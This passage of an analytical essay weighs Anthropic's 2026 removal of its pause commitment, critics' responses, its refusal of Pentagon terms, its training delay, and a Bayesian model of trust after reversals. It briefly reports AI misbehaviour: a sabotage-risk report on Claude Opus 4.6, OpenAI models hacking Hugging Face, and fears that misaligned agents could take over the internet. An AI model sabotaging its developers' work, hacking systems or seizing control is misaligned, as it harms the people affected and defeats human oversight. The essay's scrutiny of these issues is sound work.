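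Neither promise applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when a commitment to pause would be hardest to keep. If Anthropic were six months ahead, the first promise could produce a pause of at most about six months, because the pause would use up the lead. A single careless competitor releases Anthropic from the second promise, and so does a single secretive one, because Anthropic needs strong evidence about all of them.

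Williams and Freund write that under version 2, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could lower them if competitors didn't match them. They say it now starts from modest ones and will raise them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Mowshowitz adds that under version 2 a competitor had to have crossed a threshold first, or be about to, whereas Anthropic is now willing to cross one first.

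The Risk Reports partly make up for this. Anthropic might decide that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but go ahead partly because competitors' models pose similar dangers. In that case, it must publish a comparison with those competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. The report must be approved by both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that is supposed to represent the public interest in how the company is run. In other cases, approval by the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy is enough. These conditions resemble the ones METR proposed in 2023, but Anthropic no longer has to invoke an exception to a promise before it goes ahead.

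### Later revisions

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since then without restoring the promise. Version 3.1, of April 2, 2026, states that the company may pause even when neither of the two situations applies. Anthropic described this as a clarification, and any company is free to pause. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, the company writes that in other cases it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. Because this sentence expresses only an inclination, nobody could accuse Anthropic of breaking it.

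Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. This adds a check on Anthropic's managers, who can no longer choose the reviewers by themselves. Version 3.3 redefined the threshold for models that help experts develop new biological or chemical weapons.

Version 3.4 mattered more for pausing than its change log suggests, because it refined the definition of a "highly capable" model. A model now meets the definition if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. Anthropic specified that steady progress would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. It reasoned that such a trend might continue unchanged, and that the threshold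 is meant to mark the start of runaway acceleration. The exclusion fits that purpose, but both remaining promises to delay depend on this definition, so AI could be doing a very large share of Anthropic's research before either applied.

Anthropic has kept up the reporting. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on how the policy had changed since the previous report. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it finished building an automated system for finding jailbreaks on October 6, almost three months before its target date. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that in the latest Roadmap Anthropic also promises a policy proposal on the speed of AI research. These projects are useful, but the policy would not have required Anthropic to hold back a model if it had missed the deadlines.

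### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's general argument was that a company that paused alone would let the least careful companies set the pace and would lose its own ability to do useful safety research. The company acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen," so it could have kept version 2 and waited to see whether it needed the competitor clause. Karnofsky considered that option and didn't think it obviously wrong, but he believed the old requirements were already distorting Anthropic's work. He and the company also gave four specific reasons.

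Anthropic had expected to know when a model crossed a threshold, but often it couldn't tell. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. Anthropic could therefore no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing the tests didn't show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Karnofsky wrote that more than nine months after applying the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that they had been necessary.

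This explains why the thresholds failed to persuade other companies and governments, but it is a weaker reason to drop the commitment to pause at them. Anthropic had applied ASL-3 as a precaution when it could no longer rule out the danger, and it could have used the same rule to decide when to pause. OpenAI did roughly that with Astra in August. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, Chris Painter of METR gave another reason to keep definite thresholds. He feared that without them, danger could build up gradually and no single moment would set off an alarm.

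Anthropic's second reason was that governments had done little. The company had hoped that when models became dangerous, it could use the evidence to win support for rules that applied to everyone. By 2026 several governments required companies to publish safety frameworks, but the US government was more interested in competitiveness and growth. Karnofsky thought that if Anthropic paused alone and tried to warn people, it would look deluded, and its competitors would find it easier to recruit and raise money. He also argued that the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw.

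Critics replied that political will depends partly on what AI companies say. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's leaders had rarely described the situation with enough urgency, and he quotes a commenter who wanted chief executive Dario Amodei to tell the public that a pause was possible and desirable. Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real, but they say Anthropic should therefore have been pushing harder for regulation. They also think a pause might have been a credible warning that led others to act. Neither side can prove its prediction about how officials would have reacted. The criticism of Anthropic's advocacy is easier to assess, and Anthropic has since advocated more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI development, although he still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable."

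The third reason was that no company could build the required safeguards alone. Anthropic cited the research institute RAND, which had written that SL5, the highest security level it defined for AI models, was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years its models would cross thresholds requiring protection against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

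Citing SL5 overstates how hard the next step was. In version 3.0 Anthropic recommends security of roughly SL4 to the industry, even for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and Williams and Freund say the old policy's ASL-4 security standard also meant SL4. Karnofsky's point doesn't depend on SL5, though, and he may well be right that Anthropic couldn't have kept out state-backed attackers within two years. But a promise to pause until safeguards are ready makes a difference only when they aren't ready. By Anthropic's account, it recognized in 2023 that it might never achieve some of the later safeguards alone, and it hoped that governments would be helping by the time they were needed. The change by 2026 was that this hope had faded.

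Finally, the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous. If staff concluded that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company faced enormous costs or a pause. Karnofsky thought this pressure on staff was damaging the company's risk assessments. He argued that Anthropic can call a risk high in a Risk Report without automatically having to stop, and that this makes honesty easier.

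This is the most candid of the four reasons, but it also gives outsiders grounds to distrust Anthropic's assessments. On February 10, two weeks before it replaced the policy, Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold for doing an entry-level AI researcher's job. It added that this was becoming harder to rule out and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Version 3.0 then removed that threshold, at about the time an opportunistic company would have wanted to. But Anthropic wasn't avoiding the subject, since it also published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, which by its own ruling the policy didn't require.

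Removing the promise didn't remove the incentive either, because Anthropic still decides for itself whether a model is "highly capable," and deciding that it is could oblige the company to delay the model or to submit a heavily redacted Risk Report to outside review. Independent judges would be a more direct remedy. Anthropic recommends them for the industry, but requires outside review of its own reports only in narrow circumstances or when the Trust asks for it. It says that no well-established organizations do this work yet. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create such organizations, for instance by promising to be a customer.

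Karnofsky also had evidence that goals work best when a company can reach them. He credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to jailbreak for help with chemical and biological weapons. Researchers built better filters because ASL-3 required them, and departments with other priorities helped deploy them. In his view, ASL-3 worked because it was ambitious but achievable, while the standards above it were so far out of reach that they distorted planning. The Roadmap is meant to apply that lesson.

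Mowshowitz doubts that missing a Roadmap goal would embarrass Anthropic enough to have the same effect. The ASL-3 example partly supports him, because staff were working toward a standard the company had to meet before releasing a model. Anthropic also finished its jailbreak project early, which suggests that voluntary goals can work too. But it had been moderately confident of reaching that goal from the start, and the project didn't conflict with any release.

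### What Anthropic had promised

Oliver Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, as Odysseus had himself tied so that he couldn't follow the Sirens. Some said they aimed to make Anthropic's models safe from state-backed hackers and were ready to pause if they couldn't.

Evan Hubinger said something similar in public after a critic complained online in 2023 that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger replied that the conditions were very clear, quoted the sentence in bold, and suggested that the critic hadn't read the document. He added that the security requirements could trigger a pause on their own. He also cited Anthropic's promise to define the next set of limits by the time it reached ASL-3, a promise it dropped in March 2025.

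After version 3.0 came out, Hubinger said he had claimed only that the policy stated where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. He said he had always presented such policies as a step toward regulation, and that people should have less confidence in the approach now that such regulation looked very unlikely. Habryka answered that a company hasn't committed to pausing under some condition if it can change the condition whenever it likes. If Anthropic saw the policy that way, he said, it should have described the policy as a statement of current intentions.

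Hubinger's defense fits his exact words, because the critic had asked what the conditions were and he answered that. But anyone reading the exchange in 2023 would have thought he was also saying that Anthropic would pause if the conditions were met. Mowshowitz reports that Hubinger had predicted a substantial chance that the policy would eventually force a pause, which suggests he believed this himself.

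Karnofsky understood these policies differently from the start. He wanted them to make companies work harder on safeguards, to give regulators practices they could copy, and to build agreement about the risks. A substantial voluntary pause was never one of his core goals. He points out that METR's original proposal contained an escape clause and that his own later writing discussed such clauses. Habryka agrees that Karnofsky has been consistent, and objects instead to what other employees said.

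Karnofsky also regrets that the first version gave such a strong impression of unilateral commitments, but says he has seen surprisingly few specifics about who promised what and who relied on it. Some specifics come from Habryka's account of his conversations, Hubinger's comments, and Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee. In a discussion that Mowshowitz reproduces, Thomas wrote that much of the 2023 text and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 made the commitments look far more ironclad than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgment and included himself in the criticism.

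Thomas was replying to Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, who alleged that Anthropic and its staff had used the policy to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments while governments were considering stricter rules. Thomas expected that they had used it to dismiss critics, and said it had played some role in recruitment, though a smaller one than talk of not pushing the frontier. He disagreed about regulation because he thought successful voluntary commitments would have made similar laws more likely.

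The evidence supports Habryka's account more than Anthropic's description of the policy as a "living document" that it had always planned to revise. Anthropic committed in bold type to pause, except in an emergency that threatened the world. Readers could tell that the promise might not last, because Anthropic had reserved the right to revise the policy, but the promise was in force until it did so. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, denied that version 3.0 was "any kind of U-turn." That is hard to accept when Karnofsky himself calls the move away from unilateral pausing the biggest change in the new version.

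Anthropic also let people rely on the promise after influential employees had begun trying to remove it. Thomas knew of early discussions of something like version 3.0 in January 2025, and Karnofsky started pushing for the change in February. Three months later, Anthropic issued version 2.2 and still called the policy a public commitment. A company doesn't have to announce every proposal its staff are debating, and the board approved the new policy only shortly before its release. But someone who joined Anthropic in the second half of 2025 because of the promise would have had good reason to want to know about the debate.

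### Whether Anthropic should have admitted it

Williams and Freund at first reacted badly to version 3.0, mainly because dropping the promise made it more likely that Anthropic would release models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying it. They compared three options: Anthropic could keep the promise and pause, keep it and use the competitor clause when necessary, or drop it openly and add other measures. They preferred the third because they thought the first would make Anthropic lose its position and the second would tempt it to understate how much risk it was adding.

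Their approval has limits. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, so they lost less from the change than people who had believed the promise. They said Anthropic could easily have promised more, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. They also worried that other companies would follow Anthropic in weakening their commitments without copying the Risk Reports and the Roadmap. Their final verdict depends on how Anthropic carries out the new policy and how its competitors respond.

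Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic was right to announce the change early. If it was never going to keep the promise, breaking it openly in advance was more honest than breaking it quietly later or rewriting the policy just before releasing a model that violated it. But he thinks a company should face consequences for breaking a promise, even when breaking it is the right decision, because people relied on the promise and will find the next one harder to believe. He now objects when Anthropic's staff say the company is "committed" to something in the new policy, and wants them to say instead that the company intends to do it.

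Habryka criticizes the original promise more harshly but agrees about the decision. He considers the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic should never have published it. He wants the company to stop building more powerful models and campaign for a general pause, but not because of a rule it wrote by mistake. If it paused for that reason, he thinks, competitors would see a company that had sabotaged itself and wanted to hold them back too. So two of Anthropic's most persistent critics did not want it to pause merely because it had promised to. They blamed it for making a promise it could have foreseen breaking, and for benefiting while people believed the promise.

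In April 2026, Mowshowitz said he would publicly admit he had been wrong about Anthropic if it ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost to itself. That November, the company announced a delay of at least six weeks to its next frontier model, and Amodei said the delay might last longer if safety and security work had not progressed enough by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

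## Anthropic's refusal of Pentagon terms and its later training delay

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic's new scaling policy took effect without the old promise to pause, which had been the company's best-known safety promise. The same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to drop two limits on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon ordered Claude out of its systems. Nine months later, Anthropic delayed training its next model. Observers had to decide how much of the trust lost with the old promise these new sacrifices should restore.

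### The two limits

Anthropic accepted military work, and the Pentagon already used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows a later court opinion, reports that Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept those against "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans." In January 2026 Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, which ruled out both limits.

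Amodei explained the refusal two days after the meeting, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, but thought "lawful" was too weak a standard for domestic surveillance. In his view, the government could legally use AI to build profiles of Americans from records it buys without a warrant only because the law hadn't caught up.

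His objection to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human, was mostly practical. He wrote that such weapons might one day be critical to national defense, but that today's AI is too unreliable to control them. Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon improve that reliability, but the Pentagon had not accepted. Anthropic could therefore drop this limit without contradicting itself if the models became reliable enough and proper oversight existed. The limit on surveillance would be harder to drop, because better models make surveillance a bigger problem.

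Amodei said the Pentagon had threatened to remove Anthropic from its systems, to label it a "supply chain risk," and to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to drop its safeguards. He pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, since they treated Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

### The designation and the court cases

Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk on March 3. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic noted in a court brief that the Pentagon had made two designations under different laws. The company challenged them in different courts.

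Anthropic won in California, where a federal judge blocked one designation on March 26 and ruled in August that it was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley (2026), *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The D.C. Circuit appeals court declined in April to suspend the other designation, although the judges thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" while they considered the case (Bloomberg Government (2026), *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*).

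On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude not to perform functions the department considered authorized. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar its use in defense work. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case.

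The government's argument is indirect evidence about Anthropic's motives. At a hearing in May, government lawyer Sharon Swingle spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines," according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Pentagon officials would have had less reason to expect Anthropic to add more limits if they had thought the existing two were a publicity exercise. But Swingle was arguing the government's case, and predicting further demands helped make Anthropic look like an unreliable supplier.

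### What the refusal cost

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract was worth roughly 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, so an opportunistic company might give it up for good publicity.

The threatened exclusion was a much bigger risk. Defense contractors would have to stop using Claude for Pentagon work, and the Trump administration planned to cut all government ties with Anthropic. According to CGTN (2026), Anthropic's executives said the designation could cost the company billions of dollars in lost business and damage to its reputation. They had a reason to give a high figure because Anthropic was suing. But even a one-in-ten chance of losing $3 billion would have added $300 million to the expected cost, more than the contract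 was worth.

Anthropic's revenue and popularity rose after the refusal. These gains weaken the refusal as evidence of sincerity only to the extent that Amodei expected them in February. He could probably foresee goodwill from employees and from customers who disliked military AI. He may also have suspected the Pentagon was bluffing, since its threats were inconsistent and the government had never applied the label to an American company. Still, the Pentagon had told him what it would do, and most companies in his position would have looked hard for acceptable wording.

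The refusal is also hard to reconcile with a cynical reading of what Anthropic did that same week. Anthropic had just said it couldn't promise to pause alone while less careful competitors continued. The same argument would have justified accepting the Pentagon's terms, because another company could supply the models instead, and OpenAI reached its own agreement a day after Anthropic refused. So Anthropic doesn't treat competition as a sufficient reason to drop every restraint. It may have treated the two cases differently because it could lose its defense customers and still build leading models, but probably couldn't do so if it paused for years.

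### The call to slow down

On September 12, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies had to slow the rate at which they make models more capable. He wrote that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at helping to build its successors. His other reason was the incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of equally misaligned agents could take over the whole internet.

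He did not propose a halt. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. By 2026 researchers had plenty to study, and he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, similar to what employees have.
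2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to taking the first step regardless of what other companies did. Within hours, OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that he agreed and that OpenAI would also bring in evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, wrote "Dario is right." President Trump then called the premise a "sick conspiracy." A few days later, Grech (2026) noted in *Dario Is Right* that neither Altman nor Musk had since defended the position they had endorsed.

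Musk's three words and most of Altman's reply were cheap talk. The exception was Altman's promise about evaluators, because people can check whether OpenAI keeps it. Anthropic started to keep its own promise. Amodei wrote that it was working with embedded evaluators by the end of November.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that Amodei's concern was genuine but thought it clearly came second to his commercial ambitions. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf wrote that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public." Karpf also argued that all the proposals benefited Anthropic and that the company would revise them if they got in its way.

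His objection to the evaluators is persuasive. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but the government requires banks to accept supervisors. An evaluator who needs Anthropic's permission for access, and who might like a much better paid job there, has reasons to be gentle. The share sale is weaker evidence. Amodei believes Anthropic can influence the industry most when it leads, and leading takes enormous amounts of money. Someone who sincerely believed this would have taken the company public, just as an opportunist would.

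### The steps of November 30

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, after a sale that raised $81 billion, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Eleven days later, Amodei published a second essay in which he proposed legislation and announced several steps that Anthropic was taking by itself:

- Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.) The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting its weights, the files a thief would need to copy it. It also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety work, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.
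- It paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported.
- For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment.

He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay.

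The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though it thought its model slightly underestimated the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The estimate is much shorter than the six-week delay because Anthropic is delaying one training run while the rest of its research continues.

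The 14-day wait could do more, because Anthropic would repeat it with every frontier model. If the wait stayed in place throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, the group expected it to postpone full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, but the paper estimates that a 60-day wait would gain only about four months. During each wait, researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

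If the forecasts are roughly right, Anthropic's steps provide a small fraction of the year or two that Amodei had said would make a great difference. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) had compared the September plan to a driver who slows from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. After reading the second essay, he said he should have written 85 instead of 50.

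These figures describe how much the steps help the world, but a signal depends on what they cost the company, and a company could lose a fortune on a delay that made nobody safer. The cost here was probably modest too. When Anthropic starts training in January, it can use whatever its researchers discover during the six-week delay, so it should recover some of the lost time. It had already raised its $81 billion, so the announcement couldn't endanger the sale. Parekh (2026), citing Reuters, noted in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that the shares rose about 8% in early trading that day. Investors don't seem to have seen the delay as a large sacrifice, though one morning's trading isn't enough to show what it will eventually cost.

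The pause on releases might be more expensive. If Anthropic finishes a better model and keeps it from most customers for months, it will lose sales that a competitor can take. Anthropic can end this pause whenever it decides its safeguards are good enough.

### Whether new sacrifices restore credibility

Amodei thinks people should judge Anthropic by its whole record. In the November essay, he wrote that it had often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He had defended that claim in October in a reply to Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). His examples from the previous year included support for California's AI safety law SB 53, strict filters on biological questions, the delay of Claude Mythos Preview, the clash with the Pentagon, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. By his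 earlier account, cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party had cost several hundred million dollars, more than the Pentagon contract was worth.

Calvin had also made a list, which included $500 billion in deals for computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, the end of the commitment to pause, and a draft bill, shared with Congress, that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. Amodei called the spending ordinary business and defended the new scaling policy as necessary flexibility. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled the bill better, and the next month he wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. That position is less convenient for an AI company than the draft bill was, which counts against Karpf's view that Amodei supports only regulation that favors Anthropic.

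Mowshowitz agreed that the acts on Amodei's list had hurt Anthropic considerably. But he thought other considerations had forced it to act in several cases, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he repeated that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company and sometimes doesn't. His suspicion matters because an opportunistic company is about as likely as a sincere one to do what circumstances force on it, however much it hurts.

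Amodei's own strategy, which he calls a "race to the top," makes his list harder to interpret. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This may well be good for safety, but it works by making restraint profitable, and opportunistic companies will also adopt profitable restraints. Anthropic's good practices therefore reveal less about its motives as the strategy succeeds.

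In principle, a new sacrifice can fully make up for a reversal. Suppose an observer's confidence in Anthropic's sincerity fell from 50% to 40% when the company ended its commitment to pause. If a sincere company would have refused the Pentagon's terms with probability 60% and an opportunistic one with probability 30%, the refusal raises that confidence to 57%, above the original 50%. If the only new evidence were instead the training delay, and the probabilities of delaying were 60% for a sincere company and 50% for an opportunistic one, confidence would rise from 40% to 44%.

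A company that has recently disappointed its supporters has more to gain from a display of restraint, so observers should give such displays less credit. This reason for doubt hardly applies to the Pentagon refusal, because Hegseth chose the date and Anthropic had been working on its policy change for about a year. It applies more to the training delay, because Anthropic decided when to delay and how to announce it.

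Trusting a company's motives is also different from trusting its promises. A sincere company might do whatever it thinks safest at each moment, even against its own interests, and drop any earlier promise that no longer seemed wise. Its sacrifices should persuade people that it cares about safety, but nobody should plan around its commitments. To regain trust in its promises, it has to keep some when doing so requires real sacrifice. The Pentagon refusal helps restore that trust because Anthropic kept two limits already in its contracts while under threat. Anthropic had not promised the training delay, so the delay helps very little.

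### A stand now and a stand later

In April, Mowshowitz criticized Anthropic at length for ending its commitment to pause. He then said the company deserved credit for standing up to the Pentagon, even from people who thought its choices unwise. He saw much more hope in an AI company taking a particular stand "right now" than in one saying it will take a stand later.

When Amodei refused Hegseth's terms in February, he knew roughly what he was risking, and within days everyone could see the Pentagon retaliate. In 2023, by contrast, Anthropic had promised to pause without anyone knowing when the promise would apply or how long a pause would last. By the time the company knew more, its leaders no longer thought the promise was wise.

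But a stand taken now doesn't reliably show how a company will act next time. Many people drew conclusions from the delay of the first Claude in 2022, and those conclusions didn't hold once Anthropic was larger and had strong competitors. Someone deciding whether to work there, or whether a voluntary system can replace a law, needs to know how the company will behave when restraint costs far more than a $200 million contract, and the company can only try to tell them that by making a promise.

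Promises can also lead a company to take a stand. If Anthropic's contracts had not restricted surveillance or autonomous weapons, the Pentagon might never have needed to ask the company's permission. Because the limits were in writing, Hegseth had to demand their removal and Amodei had to accept or refuse in public. The old commitment to pause could similarly have forced Anthropic to announce either a pause or an exception when its safeguards fell behind. Mowshowitz is right to give more credit for the refusal than for a promise of future refusals, but the refusal depended partly on terms Anthropic had agreed to earlier.

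The November steps are a mixture of actions and promises. Amodei announced the training delay on the last day of November, so part of it had probably already happened. The remaining weeks and any extension were still promises, as was the 14-day wait. Outsiders normally can't check that wait because they can't see which models Anthropic's researchers use. The embedded evaluators could check it if Anthropic gives them the access it has promised and lets them publish what they find.

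A six-week delay to one training run, while other research continues, probably doesn't qualify as the long, costly pause that Mowshowitz said would prove him wrong about Anthropic. A longer delay would come closer, particularly if a competitor overtook Anthropic in the meantime.

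## How much a reversal takes away from the earlier signal

When a company drops a restraint that had earned it credit, observers have to decide how much of that credit to take back. Some treat the reversal as proof that the company never cared about safety, and others think it means nothing because circumstances had changed. A short calculation shows what each side would have to believe.

### The two-step calculation

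An observer who follows Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by one likelihood ratio for adopting the restraint and by another for dropping it:

odds of sincerity after the reversal = starting odds × likelihood ratio of adopting × likelihood ratio of dropping

The second ratio is the probability that a sincere company would drop the restraint, divided by the probability that an opportunistic one would. For both probabilities, the observer considers only companies that had adopted the restraint and then faced the same change in circumstances.

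The numbers in this example are illustrative. An observer starts at even odds, or 50% confidence, that a company is sincere. The observer thinks a sincere company has an 80% chance of adopting a safety restraint and an opportunistic one has a 40% chance. Adoption therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises confidence to 67%. Then the restraint becomes expensive and the company drops it. If a sincere company had a 30% chance of dropping it and an opportunistic one had a 90% chance, the reversal has a likelihood ratio of one third. The odds become 1 × 2 × 1/3, or 2 to 3, and confidence falls to 40%.

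| After adopting the restraint, the company | Probability if sincere | Probability if opportunistic | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops it, though few sincere companies would | 30% | 90% | 40% |
| Drops it, as most sincere companies would | 70% | 90% | 61% |
| Keeps it, as most sincere companies would | 70% | 10% | 93% |

The reversal lowers an observer's estimate of the probability that the company was sincere by 27 percentage points if a sincere company would have dropped the restraint 30% of the time, but by only 6 points if it would have done so 70% of the time. The estimate should stay the same only if the observer believes that a sincere company was just as likely to drop the restraint as an opportunistic one, and the reversal should be treated as proof of opportunism only if the observer believes that a sincere company would never have dropped it.

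Much of the disagreement about Anthropic's commitment to pause is about what share of sincere companies would have rewritten the policy. People who find Holden Karnofsky's reasons convincing will think most would have, while those who think a sincere company would have kept the promise until it had to choose will put the share much lower.

In the 40% case, the observer trusts the company less than before it adopted the restraint, because dropping the restraint was stronger evidence of opportunism than adopting it was of sincerity. The observer still trusts the company more than one that had the same opportunity and never adopted the restraint. A sincere company would have declined with probability 20% and an opportunistic one with probability 60%, so declining would have left the observer only 25% confident that the company was sincere.

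That ranking can flip when the restraint was easy to adopt. Suppose an opportunistic company would have adopted it with probability 60%, the figure suggested earlier for OpenAI's ban on military use. If a company adopts the restraint and then drops it, the observer ends up 31% confident, compared with 33% if the company had never adopted it.

The 67% also already included the chance of a reversal. On the original numbers, half of the companies that adopt the restraint later drop it, so 67% is the average of the observer's estimates after a company drops the restraint (40%) and after it keeps it (93%). An observer who treats adoption as near-proof of sincerity can raise that estimate only slightly when a company keeps its word. Keeping an expensive restraint deserves much more credit than adopting it did. Anthropic's refusal to drop its two limits for the Pentagon was therefore stronger evidence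 of sincerity than writing them into its contracts.

How a company carries out a reversal is further evidence, so the observer can multiply the odds by another ratio. If an opportunistic company is twice as likely as a sincere one to drop a restraint without announcing it, silence lowers the observer's confidence that the company is sincere from 40% to 25%. But an observer who already had an unannounced reversal in mind when choosing the 30% and the 90% has counted the silence and should not deduct for it again.

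### Costs already paid

A company that reverses a restraint does not recover what it has already lost by it. When Anthropic began releasing leading models, it did not get back the sales it had lost by holding back the first Claude. Whatever that delay showed about its leaders in 2022 is still evidence about them in 2022. The later releases are separate evidence, more about the company at that point than about its leaders in 2022.

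Restraints with installment costs give observers new evidence each year. Suppose that in any year when a ban is expensive, a sincere company keeps it with probability 90% and an opportunistic one with probability 60%. Each such year that the company keeps the ban multiplies the odds that it is sincere by 1.5, so four years multiply them by about 5. If the company drops the ban in the fifth year, the odds are divided by 4, because a sincere company would drop it with probability 10% and an opportunistic one with probability 40%. The observer is then slightly more confident in the company's sincerity than at the start, but would have been much less confident if the company had dropped the ban in the first year.

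Promises that tie a company's hands are different, because the company loses something only if it breaks them. If it breaks one and loses almost nothing, it never made a large sacrifice. Observers may also learn that such promises were easier to make than they had thought. They should then raise their estimate of how often opportunistic companies make them, and give less credit for similar promises by other companies.

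### Trust in motives and trust in promises

The calculation so far covers only whether the company is sincere. People who rely on a promise also want to know whether the company will keep the next one, and the same evidence can raise one probability while lowering the other.

Suppose two observers were both 67% confident that a company was sincere before it dropped a restraint. One blames the company because he thinks only 30% of sincere companies would have dropped it, while the other excuses the company because she thinks 70% would have. Both think an opportunistic company would have dropped it 90% of the time. Each can use these figures to estimate the chance that the company would keep a similar promise if it became similarly expensive.

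| Observer's view of the reversal | Confidence that the company is sincere | Chance that it keeps the next promise |
|---|---|---|
| Blames the company | 40% | 34% |
| Excuses the company | 61% | 22% |

An observer who excuses the company thinks better of its motives but has less reason to rely on its word, because the excuse implies that even sincere companies usually drop such promises. For the same reason, the observer also has less trust in similar promises by companies that have never reversed anything.

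How much a reversal weakens the earlier signal depends on whether the circumstances behind it are likely to return. If a company dropped a restraint because of a rare event, the reversal is weak evidence about whether it will keep its next promise. But Anthropic's main reason for dropping its commitment to pause was that careless competitors would continue developing AI, and an AI company will nearly always have such competitors. A legislator who finds Anthropic's argument convincing therefore has more reason to put safety requirements into law, even if the argument also improves their opinion of the company.

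### Good conduct when little is at stake

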